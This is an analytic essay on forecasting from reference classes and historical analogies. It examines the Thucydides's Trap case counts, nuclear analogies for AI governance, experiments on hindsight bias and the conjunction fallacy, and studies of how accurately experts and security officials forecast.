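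Defenders of base rates have a better reply to the tennis objection. People in forecasting tournaments must also choose among dozens of possible reference classes for every coup or election, without a formula. Those who begin with base rates still tend to do well, so choosing a class by judgement can't be hopeless. This is good evidence, but it comes mainly from questions that resolve within a year or so and have many precedents. For longer periods, defenders mention fears of coal shortages in the 1890s and food shortages in the 1960s. The details looked alarming, but anyone judging from earlier twenty-year periods would have correctly expected economies to go on growing. Sceptics can answer with nuclear weapons and the Internet, which few people would have predicted from past cases, but both sides' examples were picked because they fit.

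In an interview in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman suggested choosing several reference classes and comparing their statistics, an approach he credited to Flyvbjerg. If the statistics roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster has more thinking to do.

### Thucydides's Trap

The best-known base rate in US-China relations comes from the political scientist Graham Allison. He coined the term Thucydides's Trap for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one, after the Greek historian who wrote that the rise of Athens, and the fear it caused in Sparta, made war between them inevitable. The *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, compiled by Allison's project at Harvard's Belfer Center, lists sixteen such rivalries over the past 500 years and counts twelve as ending in war.

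The idea has reached the leaders. In Beijing in May 2026, Xi Jinping asked Donald Trump whether their countries could overcome a drift towards war, as de Guzman reported in *Xi Warns Trump of ‘Thucydides’ Trap* (2026). At the White House in September, Xi said that the Trap "can be overcome". *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap* (Wang, 2026) considers this the most consequential line of the visit. After the May meeting, the Belfer Center's *Applied History* (2026) repeated the figure of 12 in 16 and described Xi as believing that the two countries could "beat these odds". The same page cautions that history is no script for the future, but speaking of "odds" means using the count as a forecast.

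According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the researchers chose the cases by searching standard histories for competition between rising and ruling powers. They compared what they found with leading accounts of each case and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle major differences. They counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. The Center maintains that it avoided selection bias by trying to include every case rather than a sample.

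That defence works only if there is a clear rule for what counts as a case. The Center admits that no agreed measure of national power exists, and a power can "rule" a continent, a sea or a branch of trade. The researchers also relied on historians who knew how each rivalry had ended. Rivalries that led to great wars probably get more attention in general histories than those that faded away, so some peaceful cases may be missing.

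Graduate students and faculty at New York University replicated Harvard's study and listed 21 cases. They then removed those they attributed mainly to dynastic or religious rivalry, as irrelevant to the US and China, which left 12 wars in 18 cases. On the same grounds, they removed only two cases from Harvard's list, France against the Habsburgs and France against Britain, which left 10 wars in 14. They kept the Ottoman and Swedish challenges to the Habsburgs, although the Swedish king raised money as the Protestants' champion. According to the Harvard file, his main motive was security, so keeping Sweden is defensible. Removing both the Ottoman and Swedish cases would leave 8 wars in 12 on Harvard's list.

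In *Thucydides Trap*, a 2019 commentary for RSIS, a graduate school in Singapore, the political scientist Steve Chan objects to what the Harvard list leaves out. It includes Sweden's challenge to the Habsburgs but not Prussia's challenge to Austria, which led to war in 1866. It counts Germany's peaceful overtaking of Britain and France since the 1990s, but not China's overtaking of Britain, France, Russia and Japan, or Japan's of Britain, France and the Soviet Union. Adding those seven peaceful cases lowers the war rate to 52%. However, the list treats Germany's overtaking of two countries as a single case. If China and Japan also count as one case each, the rate is 67%.

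Splitting and merging cases changes the rate too. The Harvard file counts the Ottoman-Habsburg rivalry once, though it consisted of three separate groups of wars between 1526 and 1699. It counts the Second World War twice, with Germany as the rising power in one case and Japan in the other.

| How to count | Wars | Cases | War rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfer Center's list | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| The same list after NYU's exclusions | 10 | 14 | 71% |
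| Also without the Ottoman and Swedish cases | 8 | 12 | 67% |
| NYU's own list after exclusions | 12 | 18 | 67% |
| Harvard's list with the Ottoman case split into three | 14 | 18 | 78% |
| Harvard's list with the Second World War counted once | 11 | 15 | 73% |
| Harvard's list plus Prussia against Austria | 13 | 17 | 76% |
| Harvard's list plus Chan's seven peaceful cases | 12 | 23 | 52% |
| The same, with one case each for China and Japan | 12 | 18 | 67% |
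| Harvard's list since 1945 | 0 | 2 | 0% |

The first nine counts range from 52% to 78%, so they weaken Allison's figure less than his critics' tone suggests. War was the more common outcome in these lists, however one divides the Habsburg cases. The dates of the cases matter far more. The Harvard and NYU lists each include only two cases from the most recent period, and none of those ended in war.

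NYU's explanation is that states now have stronger reasons to avoid fighting, including nuclear deterrence and economic ties, and other ways to compete. That is plausible, but two cases can't show which of these reasons matters, or whether any does. The two cases also differ greatly, since only the Cold War had nuclear weapons on both sides, and in the other case Germany overtook two allies. Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, adds China's overtaking of Japan and Russia to the peaceful cases, but neither country had global leadership to lose to China, as the US does. The Trap is an analogy by Yudkowsky's test, because the US and China, two nuclear powers with closely linked economies, differ from the early cases more than most of those cases differ from one another.

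The 75% figure has no base rate to compare it with, because the case file leaves out pairs of great powers with no power shift under way. The Center notes that only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 meet its criteria. That is the share of wars that involved a power shift, but Allison's claim is about the share of power shifts that led to war. Chan points out that the US and China fought in Korea long before anyone spoke of China overtaking the US.

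The count also lacks a time limit. Suppose a rivalry has a 75% chance of ending in war and the risk is the same every year. If war has not already begun, the chance that it begins in a given decade is about 24% for a rivalry that lasts fifty years and about 13% for one that lasts a century. The rivalries in the file range from a few decades to almost two centuries, so someone planning for the next ten years could justify either number.

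Allison has taken both sides on whether the list supports a forecast. Hanania quotes an appendix to Allison's 2017 book, *Destined for War*, which lists the objection that the data set is too small to support claims about regularities. Allison's reply begins "Agreed", and he says he wanted to explore a phenomenon. But he had also written in *The Atlantic* that, judging by the historical record, war between the US and China was "more likely than not". The rate of war across sixteen very different rivalries is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it can't support a probability of war between the US and China. Chan also worries that leaders who believe the prediction might help to bring the war about.

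### Nuclear weapons and the other analogues

Most comparisons between AI and earlier technologies rest on far fewer cases than Allison's. The most common comparison is with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. They fall into four areas: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules.

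The lesson an author draws from nuclear history depends on which episode they pick. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and according to one of the reviewed works, Moscow saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. This suggests that China would reject an AI agreement that preserved an American lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, was more successful. According to the same work, this was because each superpower could by then destroy the other, so they shared an interest in keeping the weapons from other countries. An author who starts with the treaty may therefore be more hopeful about an AI agreement, but only once the US and China feel equally exposed.

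Authors also disagree about the same episode. The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before the atomic bomb existed. One study finds that he had limited or ambiguous success but made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. Another emphasises that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project anyway, and concludes that AI developers should not leave safety research until just before they build powerful systems, because rivals would be close behind.

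Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, and that software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Governments also disagree about the risks of AI, whereas everyone saw the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Some researchers propose controlling AI chips as governments control nuclear material, but chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. Anyone who obtains a trained model can also copy it, which has no close nuclear parallel.

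Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the analogy has three uses that don't depend on close similarity. It provides concepts such as deterrence, which one group of researchers adapted into a theory of how states might prevent each other from gaining control through superintelligent AI. It provides warnings about what will not work. It also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered giving an international body control of nuclear technology.

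Two of these uses hold up well, partly because so little is claimed for them. A concept can help a strategist describe a situation, and a precedent can show that an idea is not absurd, though neither gives any probability of success. The warnings are harder to defend. Hatz is right that inspections designed for uranium won't work on software, because that lesson rests on the difference between the two. But the lesson from the Baruch Plan assumes that Beijing would react to an unequal offer as Moscow did, which infers a similarity from one case. Hatz acknowledges that some of the reviewed authors raise this problem of having a single history and no way to see what else might have happened.

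The review also can't show how often the analogy helps. Hatz included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations, and left out those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely. People who considered the comparison and found it useless were less likely to write something that met these criteria.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compares nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering instead of relying on one case, and finds that each suits a different kind of AI. If AI could cause widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor, a broad international system like the one for nuclear technology may fit. If the risks are minimal, the Internet is a better model. If AI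 is dangerous but easy to obtain, Vermeer suggests looking at genetic engineering and advises caution about copying the governance of encryption.

This is more useful than arguing over which technology AI most resembles. If one official favours the nuclear model and another favours the genetic-engineering model, their underlying disagreement may be about whether dangerous AI will continue to need scarce chips, which they can investigate. Still, each of the four technologies has only one history. An official can use Vermeer's conditions to choose an analogue, but not to estimate how often that kind of governance succeeds.

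### Rules for choosing a class

An analyst should decide which cases to include before looking at how they turned out. The analyst should write down a rule that a stranger could apply, such as "every new US restriction on chip sales to China since October 2022", and specify how to treat a restriction that lasted only six weeks. Anyone who already knows the outcomes, as most specialists do, can have a colleague use the rule to compile the list.

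Anyone who claims a pattern should list the cases they left out beside those they included, with a reason for each. Chan could challenge the omission of Prussia and Austria because the Harvard list was public. Readers can't check for omissions in this way when a columnist only mentions two episodes.

It also helps to report the rate under several reference classes, as Kahneman advised, including at least one that a critic would choose. If Beijing retaliated against 60% of chip controls and 70% of all US trade restrictions on China, a forecast that it will retaliate is fairly solid. If the rates are 70% and 20%, the analyst should publish both, since an average of 45% would hide the disagreement, and explain which features of the new case make one class more relevant.

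When a class has fewer than about five cases, the analyst should widen it. For chip controls, the wider class might include other US technology restrictions, or the export controls of the Cold War. The threshold is a rule of thumb, close to the bottom of the range that King and his co-authors suggest for the easiest studies. Widening brings in less similar cases, so the narrow class should still count for something. One simple method treats the wider class as if it supplied five extra cases:

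estimate = (h + 5r) / (n + 5)

Here n is the number of cases in the narrow class, h is the number of those in which the pattern held, and r is the rate in the wider class. If the pattern held in two out of two chip episodes but in only 40% of the wider class, the estimate is (2 + 2)/7, or 57%. If it held in five out of five chip episodes, the estimate would rise to 70%. Adding five extra cases reflects a judgement about how similar the two classes are, and an analyst who thinks Cold War controls have little in common with chip controls should add fewer.

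## Experiments on hindsight, storytelling and analogy

Analysts who know how past episodes ended can't easily set that knowledge aside, even when they try. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how far such knowledge distorts judgement. A hundred students in Jerusalem read a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some facts favoured the British and others the Gurkhas, who had only about 12,000 men but were fighting on ground that suited their raids. One group of 20 read only this passage. The other four groups also read a final sentence that gave one of four possible endings as the true one. All the students then estimated from the passage how likely each ending had been.

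| Ending | Average estimate from students who read no ending | Average estimate from students who read that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won, so three of the four endings were false, but each seemed more likely to the students who believed it. Fischhoff ran six experiments of this kind, some about a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, which gave 24 comparisons. The estimate rose in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, on average.

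Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. According to the passage, British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed that the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on average on a seven-point scale, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Someone who reads the history of chip controls just after a Chinese breakthrough will probably pick out different facts from someone who reads it after a Chinese setback.

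Trying to ignore the ending hardly helped. Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, but their estimates for the ending they had read were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed what uninformed students had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. CSIS's later judgement of what US policymakers foresaw in 2022 is the same kind of guess.

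Hindsight also affects how people remember real forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked Israeli students in 1972 to estimate the chances of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's visit to China, such as his meeting Mao at least once, and 15 of his visit to the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and several months after forecasting, 116 of the students received an unexpected request to reproduce their estimates. They also marked which events they thought had happened.

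About three quarters of the participants mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is close to chance. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people may barely notice a report that something did not occur. If so, memory makes it even harder to collect cases in which a trigger had no effect.

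The students had met many surprises. By their own account, 10% of the events they had given no chance took place, as did 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But in the forecasts they remembered making, hardly anything that happened had a probability below 30%. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence considers this realistic and says that intelligence analysts rarely appear, "or allow themselves to appear", very surprised by events.

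A small memory error can make a pattern look much better supported than it is. Suppose two rival theories both put the chance of Chinese retaliation at 30% on each of two occasions, and China retaliated both times. The two episodes favour neither theory. But if a supporter of the first theory remembers its forecasts as 50% and the rival's correctly, the episodes will seem to multiply the odds in favour of the first theory by (0.5/0.3)², or about 2.8.

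### How large the bias is

Psychologists often measure such effects by *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues pooled 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (2004) and found an average *d* of 0.39. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of that size means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who don't.

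Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) had earlier pooled 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35 when the groups are of equal size. This is close to Guilbault and colleagues' result. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham called the effect small and calculated that it might change the decisions of at most 7 to 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome, and possibly of nobody. Both teams found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real-world events and case histories, which are closer to a strategist's material.

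Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success is a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues, who repeated the "answer as if you did not know" experiment with 890 people and found a *d* of 0.60. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered version of the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil, which found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who didn't. Pooling all its comparisons gave a *d* of 0.12. The other failure is a 2024 study that also measured depressive symptoms. Its title is very similar, so it may describe the same Brazilian sample.

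One or two failures don't outweigh 95 studies. But 83 of those 95 appeared in journals, which tend to favor positive results, so the true average may be lower than 0.39. The bias is probably real but modest, and it varies with how the experimenter asks the question. On its own, it would rarely make a weak pattern convincing.

### Why a good story adds confidence

Readers usually encounter two episodes of a trade war as a story, with motives and a turning point. Roese and Vohs (2012) conclude in their review, *Hindsight Bias*, that the better the story, the greater the bias. Even a surprising outcome can seem inevitable once people find an explanation that fits. They draw on the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people looking ahead can see that many causes may lead to many results, but when they look back, they start from the one result that occurred and trace it to a few causes,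 which leaves little room for chance.

An experiment from 1980 closely resembles the situation of a columnist with two cases. Craig Anderson and colleagues gave students the case histories of two firefighters, one successful and one not. For some students the successful one liked taking risks, and for others the successful one was cautious. The students then explained why risk-taking should help or harm a firefighter. According to *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023), they went on believing their explanations even after learning that both cases were invented, so the explanation itself had become a reason for belief.

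Munnich and colleagues also describe a 1995 study in which people read about 12 experiments on teaching methods. Some of the results were real and others were the reverse of what the researchers had found. Adding an explanation made the results seem more obvious. Commentators on chip controls can explain either outcome just as easily. They can say that necessity drove Chinese chipmakers to innovate if they advance after a control, or that the control cut them off from the tools they needed if they stall.

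A story can also make an event seem more probable by adding detail to it, which is mathematically impossible. For any events A and B:

P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B) ≤ P(B)

The conjunction fallacy, named by Tversky and Kahneman, is the error of judging a combination more probable than one of its parts. In their best-known example, from 1983, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination. Of these students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

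Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high.

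No forecaster contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version. The longer version may have reminded people of a route to a diplomatic break that the others hadn't considered, in which case the main mistake was the low estimate for the break alone. The experiment doesn't show which estimate was further off. But a forecaster who finds the Polish route persuasive has to rate a break for any reason as at least as likely as a break by that route.

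Critics of the Linda problem object that "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary speech, and that "bank teller", placed beside "feminist bank teller", may sound like "bank teller who is not a feminist". Asking how many of 100 such women fit each description often reduces the error. But *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, 2021), a preregistered replication, reports that neither asking for frequencies nor clarifying the wording eliminated the fallacy where it occurred. Misreading is also a weaker explanation of the Istanbul result, because those forecasters never saw the two options side by side.

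Pattern claims with a detailed mechanism are open to the same mistake. Suppose a commentator predicts that Beijing will retaliate, that American manufacturers will then run short of parts, and that Washington will give way as a result. If each step has a 60% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has about a 22% chance. Washington might also give way for some other reason, so the chance that it gives way is at least 22% and could be much higher. Each added step makes the full sequence less likely, but the steps are still worth spelling out because process tracing can test them.

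### Analogies with past wars

Thomas Gilovich showed in 1981 that an analogy can shape policy advice even when nobody argues for it. Students read about an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democratic neighbour, and recommended what the US should do. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars, the president came from New York, like Franklin Roosevelt, and the briefing took place in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, refugees fled in small boats, the president came from Texas, like Lyndon Johnson, and the building was named after Dean Rusk, secretary of state during the Vietnam War.

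These hints had no bearing on whether intervention would work, yet students who read the version with hints of the Second World War recommended a more forceful response than those who read the one with hints of Vietnam. The first set of hints brings to mind Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, and the second a war that many Americans regretted. The two groups did not differ in how closely they thought the crisis resembled either war, so the students seem not to have noticed the hints' influence. Asking commentators which precedent they have in mind is therefore useful, but it may not reveal every precedent that affected their advice.

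In January 1991, as the US went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, supporters of the war, including politicians, were openly comparing Saddam Hussein to Hitler. Barbara Spellman and Keith Holyoak asked American students who or what in the Second World War corresponded to the other participants in the Gulf conflict. Students who matched President George Bush with Roosevelt tended to match the US of 1991 with the US of the 1940s, while those who matched him with Churchill tended to match it with Britain. In a further experiment, students read summaries of the Second World War that differed in emphasis, and the emphasis affected which set of matches they chose.

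Each set of matches was consistent, so consistency couldn't show which was right. The nuclear analogy for AI has the same weakness, since an author can match today's rivalry with either the Baruch Plan or the Non-Proliferation Treaty. However, Spellman and Holyoak's results are about how people match the parts of an analogy, and do not establish that the comparison with Hitler increased support for the war. Gilovich's experiment is better evidence that analogies change advice.

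### Ways to reduce the bias

The most studied remedy is to have people explain how things could have turned out differently. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff tested it in 1977 with descriptions of scientific experiments. People who learned the results found them less surprising, and more likely to recur if the experiment were repeated, than people who only imagined getting those results. When Slovic and Fischhoff asked the first group to explain how the opposite result could have happened, the gap narrowed but did not close. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Chen and colleagues replicated the bias with 608 people and found an effect size (*d*) of 0.40, which does not measure how much the remedy helps.

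The same exercise can help specialists. Roese and Vohs describe a 1988 study of physicians who learned a patient's symptoms, several possible diagnoses and then the correct one. Physicians who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than those who didn't, though they still showed some.

Asking for too many alternatives can strengthen hindsight bias. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna and colleagues asked people for thoughts about how the British-Gurkha war might have ended differently. Munnich and colleagues report that people who had to list two thoughts considered the alternative more likely, while those who had to list ten considered it less likely. Listing ten is hard, and people take the difficulty as a sign that the alternative was far-fetched. In related experiments, the effect disappeared when researchers led people to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant,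 such as the lighting in the room. Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three alternatives.

They call the method "consistently effective", which is too generous. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not, overall, find less of it than other studies. That comparison was between different studies and combined different remedies, so it can't rule out a benefit from this method, but it does suggest that the benefit is unreliable. Munnich and colleagues had 112 online workers and 166 psychology students explain an alternative result for each of four studies, and found little sign of hindsight bias in either group. They suspect that the exercise removed it, but every participant did the exercise, so the bias may also have been absent from the start.

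Writing down a prediction doesn't seem to change how predictable the result feels afterwards. *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, by Blank, Bernstein and colleagues, compared researchers who had preregistered their studies with others who had not. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports that the comparison covered 351 people presenting posters at conferences, and that the correlation between preregistering and finding the results expected was −0.01. The researchers had chosen whether to preregister, so other differences between them could hide a small benefit. Fischhoff and Beyth's students had also written down their forecasts and still misremembered them, but a written forecast does help when someone goes back and reads it.

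A strategist who believes that Washington retreats whenever Beijing retaliates would need a few minutes per episode to write down two ways Washington could have held firm, and two reasons other than the retaliation why it might have eased the controls. Anyone who can't think of two should ask a colleague who doubts the pattern before concluding that there were no alternatives.

### From students to strategists

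Most of the people in these experiments were students judging matters they knew little about. It is unclear whether expertise protects against hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people familiar with the task, but Guilbault and colleagues, using a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation between expertise and bias, according to Roese and Vohs. The results from the Istanbul forecasters suggest that professional experience doesn't prevent the conjunction fallacy, though experts' real-world records are a better guide to how well they forecast.

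The stakes were also low, and higher stakes could increase or reduce hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who feel responsible for a bad outcome tend to protect their self-esteem by saying that nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders are more likely to say that they knew it would happen. If they are right, an interviewer who relied on the official who designed a failed chip control would underestimate how foreseeable the failure was, and one who relied on a columnist who watched it fail would overestimate it.

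Some of what looks like hindsight bias is learning. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two red and two blue draws, the chance that the next ball is blue is 50%. If it is blue, Laplace's formula puts the chance of blue on the following draw at about 57%, and it is reasonable to think blue was somewhat more likely all along. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* cites a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues in which people who learned facts about some objects misremembered their earlier estimates but also made better estimates for new objects. The same updating seems to have produced both results.

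The Gurkha experiment can't cleanly separate hindsight error from reasonable learning, because nobody knows how likely a British victory was in 1814. The stronger evidence of error is that people misreport their own earlier forecasts, which learning about the world can't justify. Roese and Vohs consider it legitimate to use what an outcome has taught us when planning the next decision, but misleading to use it when judging what someone could have known before the last one. An official who has just seen Beijing retaliate has good reason to expect retaliation more strongly next time. But if the official also remembers having expected it all along, they count the same episode twice, as the source of the rule and as a forecast that came true.

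## The forecasting records of experts, officials and AI systems

Written forecasts avoid the problem of faulty memory because anyone can compare them with what happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected such forecasts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to PanAm Post's *Why Experts Almost Always Get It Wrong* (2019), 284 experts made roughly 28,000 forecasts between 1984 and 2003. The experts included government officials, professors and journalists, and many regularly gave advice or commented on political and economic trends.

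A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a rise, a fall or no change, and experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Someone who always forecasts the base rate is well calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all.

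The experts did only slightly better than random guessing. They did worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past, and much worse than statistical models, as Collins notes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*.

A crude rule is hard to beat. Forecasts can be graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose incumbents win 80% of elections. An analyst who gives the incumbent an 80% chance every time will average 0.16. An analyst who names a winner with complete certainty each time scores 0 when right and 1 when wrong, so must be right in more than 84% of elections to do better.

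### One big idea or many small ones

The better experts differed from the worse mainly in how they reasoned. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and distrust grand theories. Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination. Hedgehogs also predicted change too often, according to a summary of the book by CXO Advisory, an investment research site. A columnist who uses the same rule to explain chip controls, oil embargoes and asset freezes is reasoning like a hedgehog. Tetlock's results are a reason to trust that columnist's forecasts less, though the rule may still be right.

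Hedgehogs also learned less from their mistakes. Experts had estimated how likely an outcome would be if their own view of events was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. These estimates imply how far they should change their minds once the outcome is known. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory, and an event occurs that had a 20% chance if the theory was true and a 60% chance if it was false. The expert's confidence should fall to 57%. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that after a surprise, foxes moved about 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs 19%. In this example, the fox would end up at 67% and the hedgehog at 76%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after a surprise that should have made them less confident.

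Experts gave many excuses for their wrong forecasts. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock described experts who insisted that the event they had predicted "will happen soon", or that overestimating a country's weapons was "the right mistake to have made". Others blamed bad luck or said they had almost been right.

Such excuses can be true. A forecaster who gives events a 70% chance should expect to be wrong three times in ten, and a coup can fail because of one locked door. But *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (Tetlock, 1998) found that experts tended to reject claims that history had nearly gone another way when those claims threatened their view of the past, and to accept them when they rescued a failed forecast. Both tendencies were stronger among experts who liked simple, settled answers. An expert who excuses a failed forecast as a near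 miss should therefore be willing to list the successful forecasts that nearly failed.

### Criticisms of the study

The choice of questions affects how accurate experts appear. If a researcher asks only questions that specialists disagree on, the study leaves out much that specialists know and other people don't, such as which countries have no realistic prospect of a coup. Tetlock's results therefore show that experts are poor at hard questions about the future, but not that expertise is worthless.

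The claim that foxes forecast better is less well supported than the finding that experts did badly. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of more than 100 books and articles, cites one study in which people who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness forecast better. It also cites a study in which people's own reports of their open-mindedness were unrelated to their accuracy. Thinking like a fox may be good advice, but a forecaster's claim to do so is weak evidence of skill.

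Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog post on the book, argues that Tetlock concentrated on the wrong result, and questions why anyone would use human experts if fitting curves to past data beats them. Curve fitting works for questions with a long series of comparable data, such as economic growth, but it doesn't help much in predicting Beijing's reaction to a kind of export control that Washington has never used before. fp21 also describes a competition in which statistical models made extreme and unhelpful predictions on topics with poor data.

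### What the later tournaments changed

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead with funding from the US intelligence community, found ways to improve forecasts, after his first study had left the impression that little could be done about bad ones. Its thousands of volunteers made nearly a million forecasts about international politics. Some, whom the project called superforecasters, were consistently much more accurate than the rest. According to fp21, forecasters without training were 36% more accurate than random guessing, while those with an hour of training in probability, base rates and the choice of comparison cases were 41% more accurate than guessing. Working in teams also helped, unless overconfident members dominated the discussion.

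Professionals made more accurate forecasts than undergraduates, but those with doctorates or more years of experience were no more accurate than other professionals. Specialists in a region were no better than other professionals at forecasting events there, and people with access to classified information did no better than those without it.

Expertise helps with some long-range questions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, re-examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on the topics where specialists had no advantage. A forecaster's good record on one subject is therefore only a rough guide to their accuracy on another.

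Analogies can improve forecasts if people use them methodically. fp21 reports that forecasters who had to consider analogies in a structured way were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for those who didn't. The figure rose to 60% for those who thought of several analogies or had direct experience of the cases, but these people may have known more, so the method may not explain all of that increase. Left to themselves, participants avoided the method because it was hard work.

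### Overconfidence among security officials

Tournament volunteers might differ from people who work on security for a living. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 officials at four advanced military colleges in Canada, the US, Norway and Italy. About three quarters were serving military officers and the rest were civilians. They came from more than forty countries, all NATO members or partners. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. They made 63,130 judgements between 2015 and 2023.

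Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman also compared them with Good Judgment forecasters and with 775 online workers who took the same survey as one group of officials.

| Probability given | How often officials were right | Good Judgment forecasters | Online workers |
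|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.250, better than 68% of them. The officials had useful knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but overconfidence cancelled it out. Their average Brier score on statements they rated at 90% works out at about 0.35, whereas answering 57% would have scored about 0.25. Officials who expressed more certainty also tended to be less accurate overall.

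Friedman's respondents leaned towards believing whatever statement they were given. He asked half of one sample for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100% at most. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110%. An official who is asked "What are the chances that Washington will back down?" may therefore give too high a figure, and a colleague could check by asking someone else for the chances that Washington will hold firm.

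A short lesson reduced officials' overconfidence. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent an average of two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 officials who did not read it. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. But 0.274 is still worse than the score they would have got by answering 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

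Most of the questions were about facts, and officials answered them quickly, without consulting colleagues or doing research. Only 2,546 of the judgements were forecasts. Officials were even more overconfident in these, though the forecasting questions may have been harder. The study is therefore good evidence about officials' intuitions, but much weaker evidence about the assessments that governments produce after weeks of work.

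Studies of real assessments are more mixed. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found them underconfident. Another, of 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation, found overconfidence that lessened over time. Friedman advises readers to treat a claim that something is likely as closer to 60% than 90%. This correction suits an official's first reaction or a confident opinion column, but it would have made the Canadian forecasts worse.

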